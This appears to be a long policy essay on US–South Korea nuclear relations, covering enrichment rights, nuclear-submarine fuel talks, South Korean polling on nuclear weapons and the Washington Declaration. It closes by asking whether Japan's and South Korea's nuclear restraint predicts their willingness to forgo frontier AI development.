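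Seoul's third argument is that enrichment would help it export reactors. South Korea has built four in the United Arab Emirates and won a contract in the Czech Republic. Its main competitors include Russia, which can offer buyers both the reactor and the fuel. Kim Gunn, South Korea's deputy negotiator in the 2015 talks, argues that Washington should want a friendly supplier that can compete with Russia and China. That is reasonable, but Korean companies have won contracts without an enrichment plant, and they could offer American fuel in future.

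The remaining argument is parity with Japan, which is more a complaint about status than a practical reason. American officials have usually answered that Japan's plants existed before its 1988 agreement, and that a Korean plant would break the 1992 declaration and make it harder to ask North Korea to give up its own plants. South Korea replies that the North broke the declaration long ago. South Korea has also accepted the IAEA's wider inspections since 2004 and thinks it has earned more trust.

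In December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, Lee called the denuclearisation of the peninsula a principle agreed by North and South and said he had no intention of departing from it. But the declaration in which they agreed to it also rules out the enrichment and reprocessing plants he wants.

The more serious American worry is South Korea's intentions. Lee opposes building nuclear weapons, but his predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, suggested that South Korea might need them, and many voters agree. Late in the Biden administration, the US Energy Department put South Korea on a list of "sensitive" countries, a label it uses for possible proliferation risks. An enrichment plant would outlast Lee's single term by decades, so Washington has to consider what a later president might do with it.

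### Why submarine fuel needs a separate agreement

A diesel-electric submarine has to come near the surface regularly to run the engines that recharge its batteries. A nuclear-powered one can stay underwater for months and travel much faster, which would help South Korea follow North Korean submarines that carry nuclear missiles. The reactor only powers the submarine, which Seoul plans to arm with conventional weapons.

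The NPT does not forbid nuclear-powered submarines, because it bans nuclear explosives and a naval reactor isn't one. South Korea's 2015 agreement with the United States is stricter. Article 13 bars South Korea from using the material it covers "for any military purpose". Jeong, Kho and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Institutional Challenges for Implementing Security Cooperation Under the 2025 ROK-U.S. Joint Statement* that the legal obstacle is the bilateral agreement and American law, not the treaty. They work at South Korea's own non-proliferation institute, so they are not looking for reasons to block the submarines.

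The suggested solution is Section 91 of the Atomic Energy Act, which allows the United States to transfer nuclear material to an ally for military use. A related provision, Section 144, covers secret information about military reactors. The president must find that sharing this information would promote the common defence without unreasonable risk.

The obvious precedent is AUKUS, the partnership under which the United States and Britain are helping Australia get nuclear-powered submarines. The three countries signed an agreement to share information, which went to the US Congress in 2022, and then one to transfer equipment and fuel, which went to Congress in 2024. This shows that Washington can supply naval fuel to a country without nuclear weapons. But South Korea would handle the fuel much more than Australia, which will receive a complete reactor with the fuel inside, because it intends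 to design its own reactor and fill it with American uranium.

A deal under Section 91 would still have to go through Congress. Just Security's *Legal and Policy Options for a U.S-South Korea Nuclear Submarine Program* concludes that even a submarine with a Korean hull and reactor would require a new agreement, which the president must send to Congress for review. Such agreements normally take effect after a waiting period unless both houses vote against them, and the president can veto that vote. Opponents would therefore find it hard to block a deal, but they could delay it, demand conditions or make the administration reluctant to submit it.

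### Keeping track of fuel inside a submarine

Inspectors normally count a country's nuclear material and check that none has gone missing. A navy can't let them aboard a submarine whenever they like, because the submarine's reactor and movements are secret. Paragraph 14 of the standard inspection agreement therefore lets a state remove material from normal inspection for a permitted military use, provided that it promises not to make explosives with it, agrees with the IAEA on how long the exemption lasts and reports the total amount and composition. Normal inspection resumes when the material returns to civil use.

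The exemption from inspection is limited. Jeong and colleagues cite a 1987 IAEA statement that enrichment and reprocessing remain subject to inspection even when the product is for a submarine. They say that moving and storing the fuel are also subject to inspection, so the exemption would begin only when the fuel went into the reactor. It would still leave a large quantity of uranium uninspected, possibly for many years.

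No state has yet used such an exemption for a submarine. Australia and Brazil have been negotiating with the IAEA for years. The United States and Britain insisted that Australia finish those negotiations before it received any fuel, and would probably ask the same of South Korea.

Seoul has tried to make its plan easier to accept by choosing low-enriched fuel, which it could not put directly into a bomb. American submarines use uranium enriched to over 90%, which would be much more dangerous if stolen or diverted. But a reactor using low-enriched fuel needs refuelling sooner than one of the same size using highly enriched fuel. South Korea still wants long intervals between refuellings, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *South Korea to build nuclear-powered submarines* (2026). This would probably require a larger reactor.

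### What Trump and Lee agreed

Trump and Lee met in the South Korean city of Gyeongju on 29 October 2025. Trump soon announced that he had approved a South Korean nuclear-powered submarine and that it would be built at a Korean-owned shipyard in Philadelphia, which had never built one. Lee said South Korea would build it at home.

The written version took two more weeks. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting with President Lee* (2025) says that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" South Korea enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel for civil purposes. This support is "consistent with the bilateral 123 agreement and subject to U.S. legal requirements". It also says that the United States "has given approval for the ROK to build nuclear-powered attack submarines" and will work with South Korea on the project, "including avenues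 to source fuel".

The wording on enrichment is weaker than it first appears because Washington only supported a process, which the existing agreement already contained, and gave no date. The wording on submarines is firmer but leaves the difficult problem of fuel unresolved. South Korea did not need American approval to build a hull, and the United States promised only to help look for a way to obtain the fuel.

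Besides the $350 billion of investment, Seoul committed in the document to buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030 and described plans for $33 billion of support for US forces in the country. It also planned to raise defence spending to 3.5% of GDP. Tariffs were a large part of the bargain, so Seoul did not make these commitments solely in return for nuclear cooperation. But its promises were measurable, while on nuclear matters it received a statement of support whose value depended on later talks. South Korea's national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, said at the time that the two sides had settled the direction and still had to negotiate the extent of any changes.

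### A year of slow talks

Formal negotiations began on 2 June 2026, seven months after the summit. A week earlier, South Korea had published its plan to build the submarines at home, launch the first in the mid-2030s and put it into service by the end of that decade. Davenport (2026), in *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines*, reads the plan as calling for fuel made in South Korea. However, Park (2026) reports in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* that Seoul aims to buy the fuel from the United States. Park's account fits better with the fact sheet and with what officials have said since.

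The delegations met in Seoul for two days. South Korea's vice foreign minister, Park Yoon-joo, said afterwards that submarine fuel would need its own agreement. A ministry official said the talks had proceeded on the understanding that South Korea would build the submarines and that the Americans "didn't elaborate further". This suggests that Washington was no longer insisting that they be built in Philadelphia, though it does not amount to American consent.

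Eliot Kang, formerly the State Department's senior official for non-proliferation, warned later that month that a fuel deal might take over a year. Lee (2026) reports in *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official* that Kang also thought public demands for a South Korean bomb made the negotiations harder. Four Democratic senators had written to Trump in January with concerns about his promises, and in June a Senate committee asked the Pentagon for a report by February 2027 on the project's scope, regional effects and proliferation risks.

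Trump and Lee met again in New York on 22 September, for about 30 minutes. Wi said they had confirmed that both wanted to deepen cooperation on submarine fuel, enrichment and reprocessing. A White House official stressed shipbuilding instead, according to The Korea Times' *Lee, Trump discussed shipbuilding in brief New York meeting* (2026). Both accounts may well be accurate, since South Korea has shipyards that Trump wants and Lee was trying to use that interest to get the nuclear talks moving.

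Seoul's attempt to use ships as leverage for uranium hadn't worked by late October. An American official visiting South Korea said that enrichment and reprocessing would need more discussion under the 123 agreement. Park (2026) adds in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* that many people blamed the delay partly on an unrelated dispute over Coupang, an American e-commerce company that does most of its business in South Korea. Bargaining over many issues at once carries this risk, because Washington can also hold up nuclear talks over a trade dispute.

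South Korea's arms procurement agency nevertheless approved the basic acquisition strategy for the submarine, called Jangbogo N, on 6 November, with a start in 2027. It skipped the usual feasibility study to save time, according to 星島日報's *韓國加速核潛艇項目「張保皐N」，惟與美國燃料談判陷入停滯* (2026). The approval covers only the first vessel, and the agency had not settled the price. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reports that Seoul was pursuing a fuel agreement under Section 91 but had held only one vice-ministerial consultation on it.

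Starting to build a submarine before its fuel is secure looks reckless, since South Korea could end up with a very expensive vessel that it cannot run. It may also be good bargaining, because Washington may find it harder to stop a project that is well under way, as with the Tokai and French plants.

Shin Beom-chul, a former vice defence minister, expects the Democratic victory in the November midterms to bring more constraints because many Democrats care about non-proliferation. The party has taken no position against the submarines, however. At a parliamentary hearing on 18 November, a South Korean official confirmed that the government was still seeking a separate military agreement. Lawmakers from both main parties planned to visit Washington after their session ended in December to win over leading Democrats, according to 송 (2026), in *여야, 핵잠 열쇠 쥔 美민주당 설득 나선다*. As of early December,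 South Korea had neither fuel for the submarines nor consent to enrich or reprocess.

### Comparing terms with the best-treated ally

For decades, South Korea has kept its promise not to build nuclear weapons while arguing about what else the promise rules out. An ally that forgoes a weapon still has to settle how close it may come to having one, and its answer can change as its industry grows, its neighbours arm or its protector becomes less reliable. Continued bargaining therefore isn't a sign that the promise is failing. But some of Seoul's requests would shorten the time it would need to break the promise, so Washington can't treat every request as merely technical.

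Seoul judges its own terms against those other countries get, pointing to Japan on enrichment and reprocessing and to Australia on submarine fuel. In 2026 the Trump administration gave it another comparison by announcing a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that reportedly left out a ban on enrichment. Saudi Arabia has no commercial reactors and has resisted stricter inspections. Connery (2026), in *Operationalizing U.S.–ROK Nuclear Cooperation*, expects that if Congress lets the Saudi deal through, Seoul will argue that Washington can no longer blame Congress for refusing South Korea.

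The comparisons with Japan and Australia are each fair, but less so when combined. Japan has no nuclear-powered submarines, and Australia has promised under AUKUS not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. South Korea would like both Japan's right to enrich and reprocess and Australia's submarines, a combination that the United States has not given to any ally without nuclear weapons. Jeong and colleagues seem to recognise this difficulty, as they recommend that South Korea buy its naval fuel abroad, give up making it at home, and seek civil enrichment separately and in stages.

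An AI agreement would probably produce the same kind of comparison. If Washington let Japan keep a cluster of 27,500 Rubin GPUs for robots, South Korea would ask why it should stop at 10,000. If Britain held a copy of an American model's weights, Japan and South Korea would both want one. Both governments could accept fairly strict terms more easily if no similar ally had better ones.

Washington could promise equal treatment in writing. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States, which also entitles it to terms no worse than those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. Such a clause would help a South Korean president defend a limit on AI to a domestic audience. But it would also make any exception for one ally available to the others, so Washington would have more reason to refuse the first request for one.

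## South Korean support for nuclear weapons and the Washington Declaration

Most South Koreans say they want their country to have nuclear weapons, yet every government since the early 1980s has kept its promise not to build them. The United States tries to make that promise easier to keep by reassuring South Korea, through statements, meetings and visible deployments, that it would defend the country. Its most elaborate recent attempt was the Washington Declaration of April 2023. Polls from before and after the declaration let us check whether it made South Koreans more willing to go without nuclear weapons.

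### What the polls ask

The Asan Institute has the longest series of polls on whether South Korea should develop nuclear weapons. A majority has supported doing so in every survey since 2010. Support was lowest at 54.8% in 2018, a year of summits with North Korea, and reached a record 80% in February 2026, according to the institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026).

Gallup Korea and the Korea Institute for National Unification (KINU), a state research institute, also run regular surveys. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American research organisation, ran a detailed poll in 2021.

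| Pollster | Question, in short | Date | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asan Institute | Should South Korea develop nuclear weapons? | February 2026 | 80% |
| Gallup Korea | Should South Korea possess nuclear weapons independently? | August 2026 | 65% |
| KINU | Should South Korea have nuclear weapons? | 2024 | 66% |
| Chicago Council | Should South Korea develop its own nuclear weapons? | December 2021 | 71% |

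The gap between the Asan and Gallup results is much too large to be sampling error, but the two pollsters use different questions and methods, so it isn't evidence that support fell during 2026. Gallup's trend is much flatter than Asan's, with 60% in favour in September 2017, just after North Korea's sixth nuclear test, and 65% in August 2026.

The August poll came soon after Trump's cut to joint military exercises. Bloomberg, quoted in *Majority of South Koreans Want Nuclear Arms* (Goddard, 2026), took the result as a sign of concern about American reliability. Such concern may explain some of the support, but Gallup found only a small rise since 2017, so most of the support was probably there already.

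Support also crosses party lines. The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026) reports that 78% of the conservative opposition's supporters and 60% of those who back President Lee's party were in favour, although Lee opposes building nuclear weapons. In Japan, most people oppose having them.

Fear of North Korea explains only some of South Korean support for nuclear weapons. In the Gallup poll, 55% of respondents did not think North Korea would start a war, and 58% of that group still wanted nuclear weapons. When the Chicago Council asked supporters for their main reason, 39% chose threats other than North Korea, 26% chose national prestige and 23% chose the North Korean threat. An American promise to retaliate against North Korea does little to satisfy supporters whose main reason is prestige.

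### Adding the costs to the question

A general question about nuclear weapons leaves out the likely consequences of acquiring them, so Asan asks follow-up questions that each mention one. In the question about American troops, for example, Asan tells respondents that a nuclear programme could weaken trust between the allies and lead the United States to withdraw its forces. The 2025 figures come from *Worth the Squeeze* (Lee and Kang, 2025).

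| Consequence mentioned | Support, 2025 | Support, 2026 | Support in 2026 among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 80.0% | 84.8% |
| International sanctions | 68.1% | 63.0% | 69.7% |
| Withdrawal of US troops | 59.2% | 52.2% | 59.9% |
| Nuclear facilities and tests in South Korea | 57.2% | 54.1% | 60.8% |

Leaving out people who were unsure, as the last column does, South Korean support under each of the three conditions was slightly higher in 2026 than in 2025. The unadjusted figures make South Koreans look more sensitive to the drawbacks in 2026 because that year's answers leave room for people who were unsure, while the 2025 answers add up to 100%. The 2026 figures do show that the drawbacks make people hesitate. When the question mentioned American troops, 12.9% had no opinion, compared with 5.7% on the basic question.

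Asan's results still overstate how determined South Koreans are, because a real weapons programme would probably bring all these consequences at once. The survey doesn't show how many people would accept all of them together, but its results imply a range. Support would be about 52%, still far below 80%, if the same people dropped out each time, and only about 9% if each consequence put off a completely different group. The true figure is presumably nearer 52%, since someone who worries about sanctions probably also worries about losing American troops.

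The questions are also vague about how large each cost would be. Asan's question on sanctions gives no figures for how much income respondents might lose or for how long. Lee and Kang mention an experiment in which support fell once respondents heard such figures. Support also seems to fall when a cost is easier to picture. In 2026, 60.4% of Asan's respondents wanted the United States to bring nuclear weapons back to South Korea, but only 35.4% would accept them in their own area.

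Other surveys have found larger drops. In KINU's 2023 survey, support fell from about 60% to about 37% when the question mentioned sanctions. The drop was smaller in 2024, so people may have become more willing to accept sanctions in exchange for nuclear weapons. The Chicago Council, however, found that warnings about consequences made fairly little difference. KINU has also asked people to choose between American troops and South Korean nuclear weapons. In 2023, about half chose the troops and a third chose the weapons, but in 2024 the weapons led by 45% to 41%.

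South Korean support for nuclear weapons reflects a real concern. Lee and Kang read it mainly as dissatisfaction with the present means of deterring North Korea, and that seems about right. A voter can tell a pollster that South Korea should have nuclear weapons without deciding what to do about the sanctions.

### What experts and officials want

The people who would have to make that decision are more cautious. Perry World House's *Breaking Bad* reports a survey of South Korea's "strategic elites", people who work on or influence security policy. Only 34% supported nuclear weapons, 13% were unsure, and the remaining 53% or so were opposed. They probably know more about the likely sanctions, and some would have to negotiate with Washington afterwards.

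Their opposition depends heavily on the alliance. Of those opposed, 51% said they would change their minds if a future American government abandoned South Korea, for instance by withdrawing its ground troops. That would raise support by about 27 points to around 61%, close to what Gallup finds among the general public.

The prospect of losing American troops can therefore raise or lower South Korean support for nuclear weapons. Fewer South Koreans want a bomb if they expect the troops to leave because of it. If the troops leave first, more of them want one, and Washington can no longer threaten withdrawal, its strongest threat. Park Chung-hee began his programme in the 1970s after an American withdrawal, and the elite survey suggests that a similar decision could have a similar effect today.

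### The bargain of April 2023

In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that if the North Korean threat grew worse, South Korea might host American nuclear weapons or build its own. It was unusual for a sitting president to say this openly. Three months later Yoon and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration at a summit in Washington.

The United States promised South Korea a larger part in nuclear planning. The two governments set up a Nuclear Consultative Group, where officials discuss how the United States might use nuclear weapons in a Korean war and how South Korea's non-nuclear forces would support their use. Washington also promised to "make every effort to consult" Seoul before using nuclear weapons on the peninsula, and to send more of its nuclear forces on visits there.

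In return, Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT and to its 123 agreement with the United States. *Breaking Bad* says that Washington wanted the NPT commitment in writing. South Korea was already bound by both agreements, so it took on no new legal duty. But the declaration made it awkward for Yoon to raise the idea of a South Korean bomb again, which was probably the main benefit to the United States.

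The United States did not agree to station nuclear weapons in South Korea, where it had last kept them in 1991, and the American president alone would still decide whether to use them. The United States promised to make every effort to consult South Korea, which is weaker than a promise to consult and much weaker than a veto. The two sides soon disagreed in public about how far the agreement went. A senior South Korean official said people would feel as if they were sharing nuclear weapons with the United States, and a White House official replied that this was not nuclear sharing.

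The consultative group held its first meeting in Seoul on 18 July 2023. The White House's *Joint Readout of the Inaugural U.S.-ROK Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2023) calls it an "enduring mechanism" for strengthening the alliance. On the same day an American submarine armed with nuclear missiles arrived in Busan, the first such visit in about four decades. The submarine was meant to be seen by South Koreans as much as by the North. Its visit added little to what the United States could do in a war, because its missiles can reach North Korea from thousands of kilometres away.

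The Washington Declaration looked like a good bargain for both governments. Seoul joined discussions that Washington had largely kept to itself, and Washington got a public promise from Seoul not to build nuclear weapons, without giving up control of any of its own. But the deal might also have taught Seoul that hinting at building a bomb wins concessions.

### From Biden and Yoon to Trump and Lee

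The group made fairly quick progress while Biden and Yoon were in office. In July 2024 the two presidents approved guidelines for nuclear deterrence and operations on the peninsula. The text is secret, but a South Korean official said it assigned American nuclear forces to missions there in both peacetime and war. That September, officials from both countries spent two days in Washington working through a simulated crisis, the first exercise of its kind, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Joint Statement on the U.S.-ROK Nuclear Consultative Group Simulation* (2024).

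Yoon lost office for declaring martial law in December 2024, and Trump replaced Biden in January 2025. The group held its fourth meeting just before Trump took office and did not meet again for eleven months. At the fifth meeting, in December 2025, the United States repeated its commitment to defend South Korea with its full range of forces, including nuclear ones, according to The Korea Times' *US reaffirms extended deterrence commitment to S. Korea under Trump's 2nd term* (2025).

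That meeting's statement left out the usual language on the North Korean nuclear threat. The group restored it after its sixth meeting, in June 2026, and named North Korea's denuclearisation as a shared goal for the first time in a joint statement, according to Herald Business' *Seoul and Washington push back against China's tacit acceptance*. South Korea had reason to want this in writing because it fears that Trump might accept the North as a nuclear power in return for a deal.

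The U.S. Department of War's *Joint Press Statement on the Sixth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2026) says that the two sides also signed guidelines at the June meeting for protecting the information they share. The guidelines matter because American officials won't discuss nuclear plans in any detail with people they don't trust to keep them secret. The two sides also reviewed how they would consult during a nuclear crisis and continued work on combining South Korean conventional forces with American nuclear ones.

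They were due to meet for the seventh time in Washington on 7 and 8 December 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026). Kim Jong Un had just made a state visit to Beijing, where neither he nor Xi Jinping mentioned denuclearisation in public.

The group has therefore survived a change of president and party in both countries, which many observers would not have predicted in early 2025. Lee's progressives might have dropped a project so closely linked to Yoon, and Trump has shown little attachment to Biden's agreements. The group has probably lasted partly because it costs little and commits neither president to much.

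It has not given Seoul much influence over other American decisions about its defence. The group's agenda includes exercises, but Seoul had no say when Trump cut the drills in August. The group was also supposed to report to the two defence ministers at their annual meeting, which the allies had expected to hold in October but have postponed until early 2027 (Bahk, 2026, *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027*).

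### Did the public feel reassured?

If the declaration reassured the public, support for nuclear weapons should have fallen after April 2023. Three surveys measured this support in the years before and after. One is a joint poll by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo and the East Asia Institute, a Seoul research organisation, reported in Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea’s nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning*.

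| Survey | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asan Institute | 70.2% (March), 64.3% (November) | 66.7% (March, before the declaration) | 70.9% (April) |
| KINU | 69% | 60% (April–May) | 66% |
| JoongAng Ilbo and East Asia Institute | 69.6% | 58.5% | 71.4% (August) |

KINU and the JoongAng poll both show support falling by about ten points in 2023. The timing suggests that the declaration reduced support, but some of the drop may have had another cause. Asan had already recorded a fall of about six points during 2022, and KINU had begun its interviews before the two presidents met. The drop didn't last. By August 2024 the JoongAng poll showed more support than it had two years earlier, and 47.4% of respondents doubted that American nuclear protection was enough to deal with the North.

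Trust in the United States is a more direct test. The Asan Institute asks South Koreans whether the United States would use nuclear weapons if North Korea attacked the South with them. In its surveys of November 2022, March 2023 and April 2024, between 52.9% and 54.4% thought it would. With about 1,000 respondents in each survey, a difference that small could easily be chance. The figure was 48.9% in March 2025, and the institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2025* (2025) notes that confidence had hardly changed despite the allies' efforts to make deterrence more visible.

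Lee and Kang conclude that the declaration may have reassured experts and policymakers but had no discernible effect on the public. These polls can't rule out that support would have risen faster without it. For example, North Korea and Russia signed a defence treaty in June 2024, which may have cancelled out some of the declaration's benefit. Still, a large effect on public opinion should have been clearer in the polls.

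Public opinion may be a poor measure of whether the Washington Declaration reassured South Korea, because most of the Nuclear Consultative Group's work is secret and few voters could say what it does. The group's effect on the officials who take part may matter more, since they learn a good deal about American plans and a president would need their advice before starting a weapons programme. It is reasonable to guess that the declaration reassured them, but we don't have surveys of South Korean officials from before and after April 2023 to confirm it.

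### Why trust and support rose together

In February 2026 Asan found that the share of South Koreans who thought the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them had risen by about ten points to 59.1%, the highest since 2022. In the same survey, support for a South Korean bomb reached a record 80%. The usual account of reassurance doesn't predict this combination. Since the two figures add up to 139.1%, at least 39% of respondents both trusted the American guarantee and wanted South Korea to have nuclear weapons.

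KINU found the same combination in the summer of 2025, when 71.3% of South Koreans said they trusted American nuclear protection, more than twice the level in the other countries it surveyed. Its lead researcher, Lee Sang-shin, concluded that the debate about a South Korean bomb is "not necessarily rooted in distrust" of the United States, according to *3 in 4 Americans back maintaining, increasing U.S. troop presence in Korea* (2025).

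One explanation is that people want insurance. They may think the United States would probably help but still not want to rely on it entirely. Even in 2026, only 49.5% of Asan's respondents thought the United States would use nuclear weapons if that put its own territory at risk. Lauren Sukin offers a less obvious explanation in *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire* (2020), which reports a survey experiment in South Korea that varied how credible the American nuclear guarantee appeared. A more credible guarantee made respondents more interested in a South Korean bomb, although reassurance is usually expected to make them less interested.

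Sukin argues that people who are confident the United States would use nuclear weapons may fear that it would do so too readily and entrap their country in a nuclear war. A nuclear war in Korea would kill Koreans first, and an American president could start one against Seoul's wishes. If South Korea had its own weapons, it might depend less on that president's judgement.

The experiment is stronger evidence of causation than a poll because it assigns versions to respondents at random. But it measures public reactions to a hypothetical situation, so it is weaker evidence about what governments do. The Asan figures fit Sukin's argument and the insurance explanation equally well, because Asan didn't ask people why they wanted the weapons.

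If Sukin is right, the different parts of the declaration could have opposite effects. A visit by a missile submarine makes American nuclear use more believable, which eases the fear of abandonment but may worsen the fear of entrapment. Consultation could ease both fears, provided South Koreans believe Washington would listen. But consultation happens in private, so the public sees less of it than of the submarine visits, which are shown on television.

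Jiyoung Ko's *Alliance and Public Preference for Nuclear Forbearance* (2019) also uses South Korean evidence to study how an alliance affects the public's willingness to go without nuclear weapons. In Asan's 2026 polling, about a third of the people who supported a bomb stopped doing so when the question mentioned that American forces might leave. This group included both people who had trusted the American guarantee and people who had not. The alliance may restrain them mainly because they have something to lose by damaging it, and only partly because it makes them feel safe.

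That would also explain why the declaration changed the polls so little. It gave South Koreans somewhat more reason to trust the United States, but it hardly changed what they would lose by building a bomb. In the same survey, 97.1% thought the alliance would still be necessary in future and 82.3% wanted American troops to stay. As long as a weapons programme would put the alliance and the troop presence at risk, a government has good reason to ignore the 80%.

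### Would Washington accept a South Korean bomb?

South Korea's restraint therefore depends partly on how it expects the United States to react. Trump said during the 2016 election campaign that Japan and South Korea might get nuclear weapons anyway, and that this could be a good thing. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, once argued that balancing China should sometimes come before preventing proliferation. Since taking office, he has said that the United States would "strenuously oppose" allies getting nuclear weapons, although he was speaking mainly about Europe.

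Of the 42 American experts CSIS interviewed, 19 saw opinion becoming more favourable to allied nuclear weapons, though most of the 19 were not supporters themselves. Only four of the 42 reported direct support or advocacy for such weapons in their circles. The other 15 who saw a shift gave mixed answers, such as that people now discuss the subject more openly or regard allied weapons as inevitable. CSIS chose the interviewees, all researchers and academics, so the numbers are weak evidence of what American voters or Congress think.

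Thirty of the experts thought it highly unlikely that the United States would formally adopt a policy of letting allies build nuclear weapons. One obstacle is that Congress has required economic and military sanctions against states, including allies, that break nuclear safeguards or test a device. A president who sympathised with Seoul would still have to deal with that requirement.

An American government might also not object very hard. Seven of the 42 experts thought such tacit acceptance was increasingly plausible, and another five could imagine it in the long run or after an extreme shock such as a war over Taiwan. Thirty-five believed that the bureaucratic process that used to catch and slow changes in nuclear policy had become much weaker or no longer existed. A few people around the president could therefore change American policy more quickly than one would expect from the formal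 rules.

Softer American opposition would weaken one of the main constraints keeping South Korea from building a bomb. It would also make bargaining as Yoon did in 2023 riskier for Seoul. CSIS reports that some experts worry an ally might hint at building nuclear weapons to get a firmer guarantee, only for Washington to take the hint seriously and tell it to go ahead. South Korea would then have lost the reassurance it wanted, and would still need American protection while it built the weapons, which the experts expected to take at least ten years.

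## Does nuclear restraint predict restraint in AI?

Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for protection, and both have kept their promises not to build nuclear weapons. It is tempting to conclude that they would make and keep a similar promise about frontier AI. The argument goes like this:

1. Japan and South Korea have gone without nuclear weapons largely because the United States protected them and put pressure on them.
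2. Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons in the ways that made this restraint possible.
3. The United States can offer the same protection, and apply the same pressure, over AI.
4. So Japan and South Korea would probably agree to forgo frontier AI.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Most use nuclear history as a source of concepts, warnings and ambitious ideas, which doesn't require the two technologies to be very similar. The argument above is a forecast, which does require this, so it could fail because of differences that hardly matter to most of these works.

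### Did protection and pressure cause the restraint?

The claim is close to true for South Korea. Seoul dropped its French reprocessing plant within weeks of a serious American threat to its nuclear fuel and credit, and ended the weapons work after Washington promised to keep its troops in place. It is perhaps half true for Japan. American protection made a bomb less useful, but Japan also had an export economy to protect, a public that hated nuclear weapons, and many organisations that could block a policy change.

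Those other causes would do little to hold Japan back in AI. A prime minister would break no taboo by funding a large AI model, and several of the works in Hatz's review point out that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to produce agreement about the danger. The blocking organisations might even work against a limit on AI. If they tend to preserve existing policy, as Hymans argues about nuclear energy, they would help to preserve Noetra, the state-backed robot AI company with 44 investors.

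Looking only at Japan and South Korea also makes American protection seem more effective than it was. Britain and France were American allies when they tested their first bombs, in 1952 and 1960. Both did so before the NPT existed and before Washington regularly punished such programmes, and no country under American nuclear protection has followed them since. That is a good reason to discount the two cases when predicting nuclear restraint, but AI today is more like nuclear weapons in the 1950s, with no treaty against building frontier models and no record of sanctions on allies that try.

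### Is frontier AI similar in the ways that matter?

American nuclear weapons can do much of what Japanese ones would do, because their main use is to deter an attack, and they can do this from a submarine without anyone in Japan handling them. An AI model is useful only when people use it, so the United States would have to give Japan access every day.

This makes the AI promise easier to trust in some ways. Allies can check daily whether Washington is keeping it, whereas only a war would test the nuclear guarantee. Keeping it also earns American companies money and puts no American city at risk. But Washington can break or weaken it in peacetime. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) lists ways a supplier could exploit dependent states short of a full cut-off, such as copying their data, holding back the best capabilities or imposing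 worse terms of trade.

Civil and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. The NPT could ban nuclear explosives while permitting nuclear power, although enrichment and reprocessing serve both. A general-purpose AI model that can find and repair flaws in a bank's software can also find flaws in an enemy's, and developers cannot build a version with only the first ability.

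A limit on frontier AI could instead separate training from use. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short essay based on the blueprint, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Under such a limit, Japan and South Korea could run models trained in California as much as they liked. This distinction is workable and clearer than some in the nuclear field, but it would leave both countries with no say in how those models are trained.

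Large training runs are fairly visible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that frontier development may continue to need big computing clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor, though better algorithms could change this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that tracking the location of all AI chips would make a secret data centre much less likely. Neither Japan nor South Korea could easily hide one, since their parliaments and newspapers scrutinise spending.

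It is harder to monitor what a known data centre is used for, because the same GPUs can run an American model for hospitals one month and train a forbidden one the next. South Korea's planned cluster could reach 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks, so an annual inspection would be of little use. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with enrichment plants, but they can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is. Hatz also cites work by Sastry and colleagues on two limits of the comparison between chips and uranium: chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and the release of a finished model's weights, which anyone could then copy, has no nuclear equivalent.

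The biggest difference is how long an unused capability lasts. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so Japan's stock will remain a possible source of weapons material for as long as anyone can plan, even if the country never separates any more. AI chips lose much of their value within about five years, and engineers who stop training large models soon fall behind. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, a team that stopped for three years and learned nothing from outside would need 27 times as much compute as its rivals to get the same result.

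Falling behind may also become harder to reverse. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argues that leading developers increasingly use their own AI agents for research, so a country without such agents would catch up more slowly. Access to American models would only partly solve this, because Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

Forgoing nuclear weapons was easier for Japan to accept than forgoing frontier AI would be, because Japan could keep some ability to build a bomb later without appearing to build one. Keeping a similar option in AI means continuing to train fairly large models. An ally would therefore want any limit on training to be high enough to keep its engineers in practice, but raising the limit would reduce how much the ally gives up.

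Forgoing frontier AI could also cost the two economies more than forgoing nuclear weapons did. Nuclear weapons bring in no revenue, and going without them saved both countries money, whereas frontier AI might become one of the world's largest industries. How much an abstaining ally would lose depends on whether the profits go mostly to the companies that make models or to those that use them. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their economies. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, similarly argues that makers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the value, and that much of the rest could go to countries with factories, expertise and trusted brands. Japan and South Korea have plenty of all three. But Forethought presents this as the optimistic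 case, and also considers a future in which the United States produces 99% of world output.

On current plans, Japan and South Korea would lose only modestly by forgoing frontier AI, it seems, because neither is close to leading in models and both would keep selling chips, materials and machines. But this loss is much more uncertain than the loss from forgoing nuclear weapons, and a government signing a twenty-year agreement would have to worry that it could turn out to be large.

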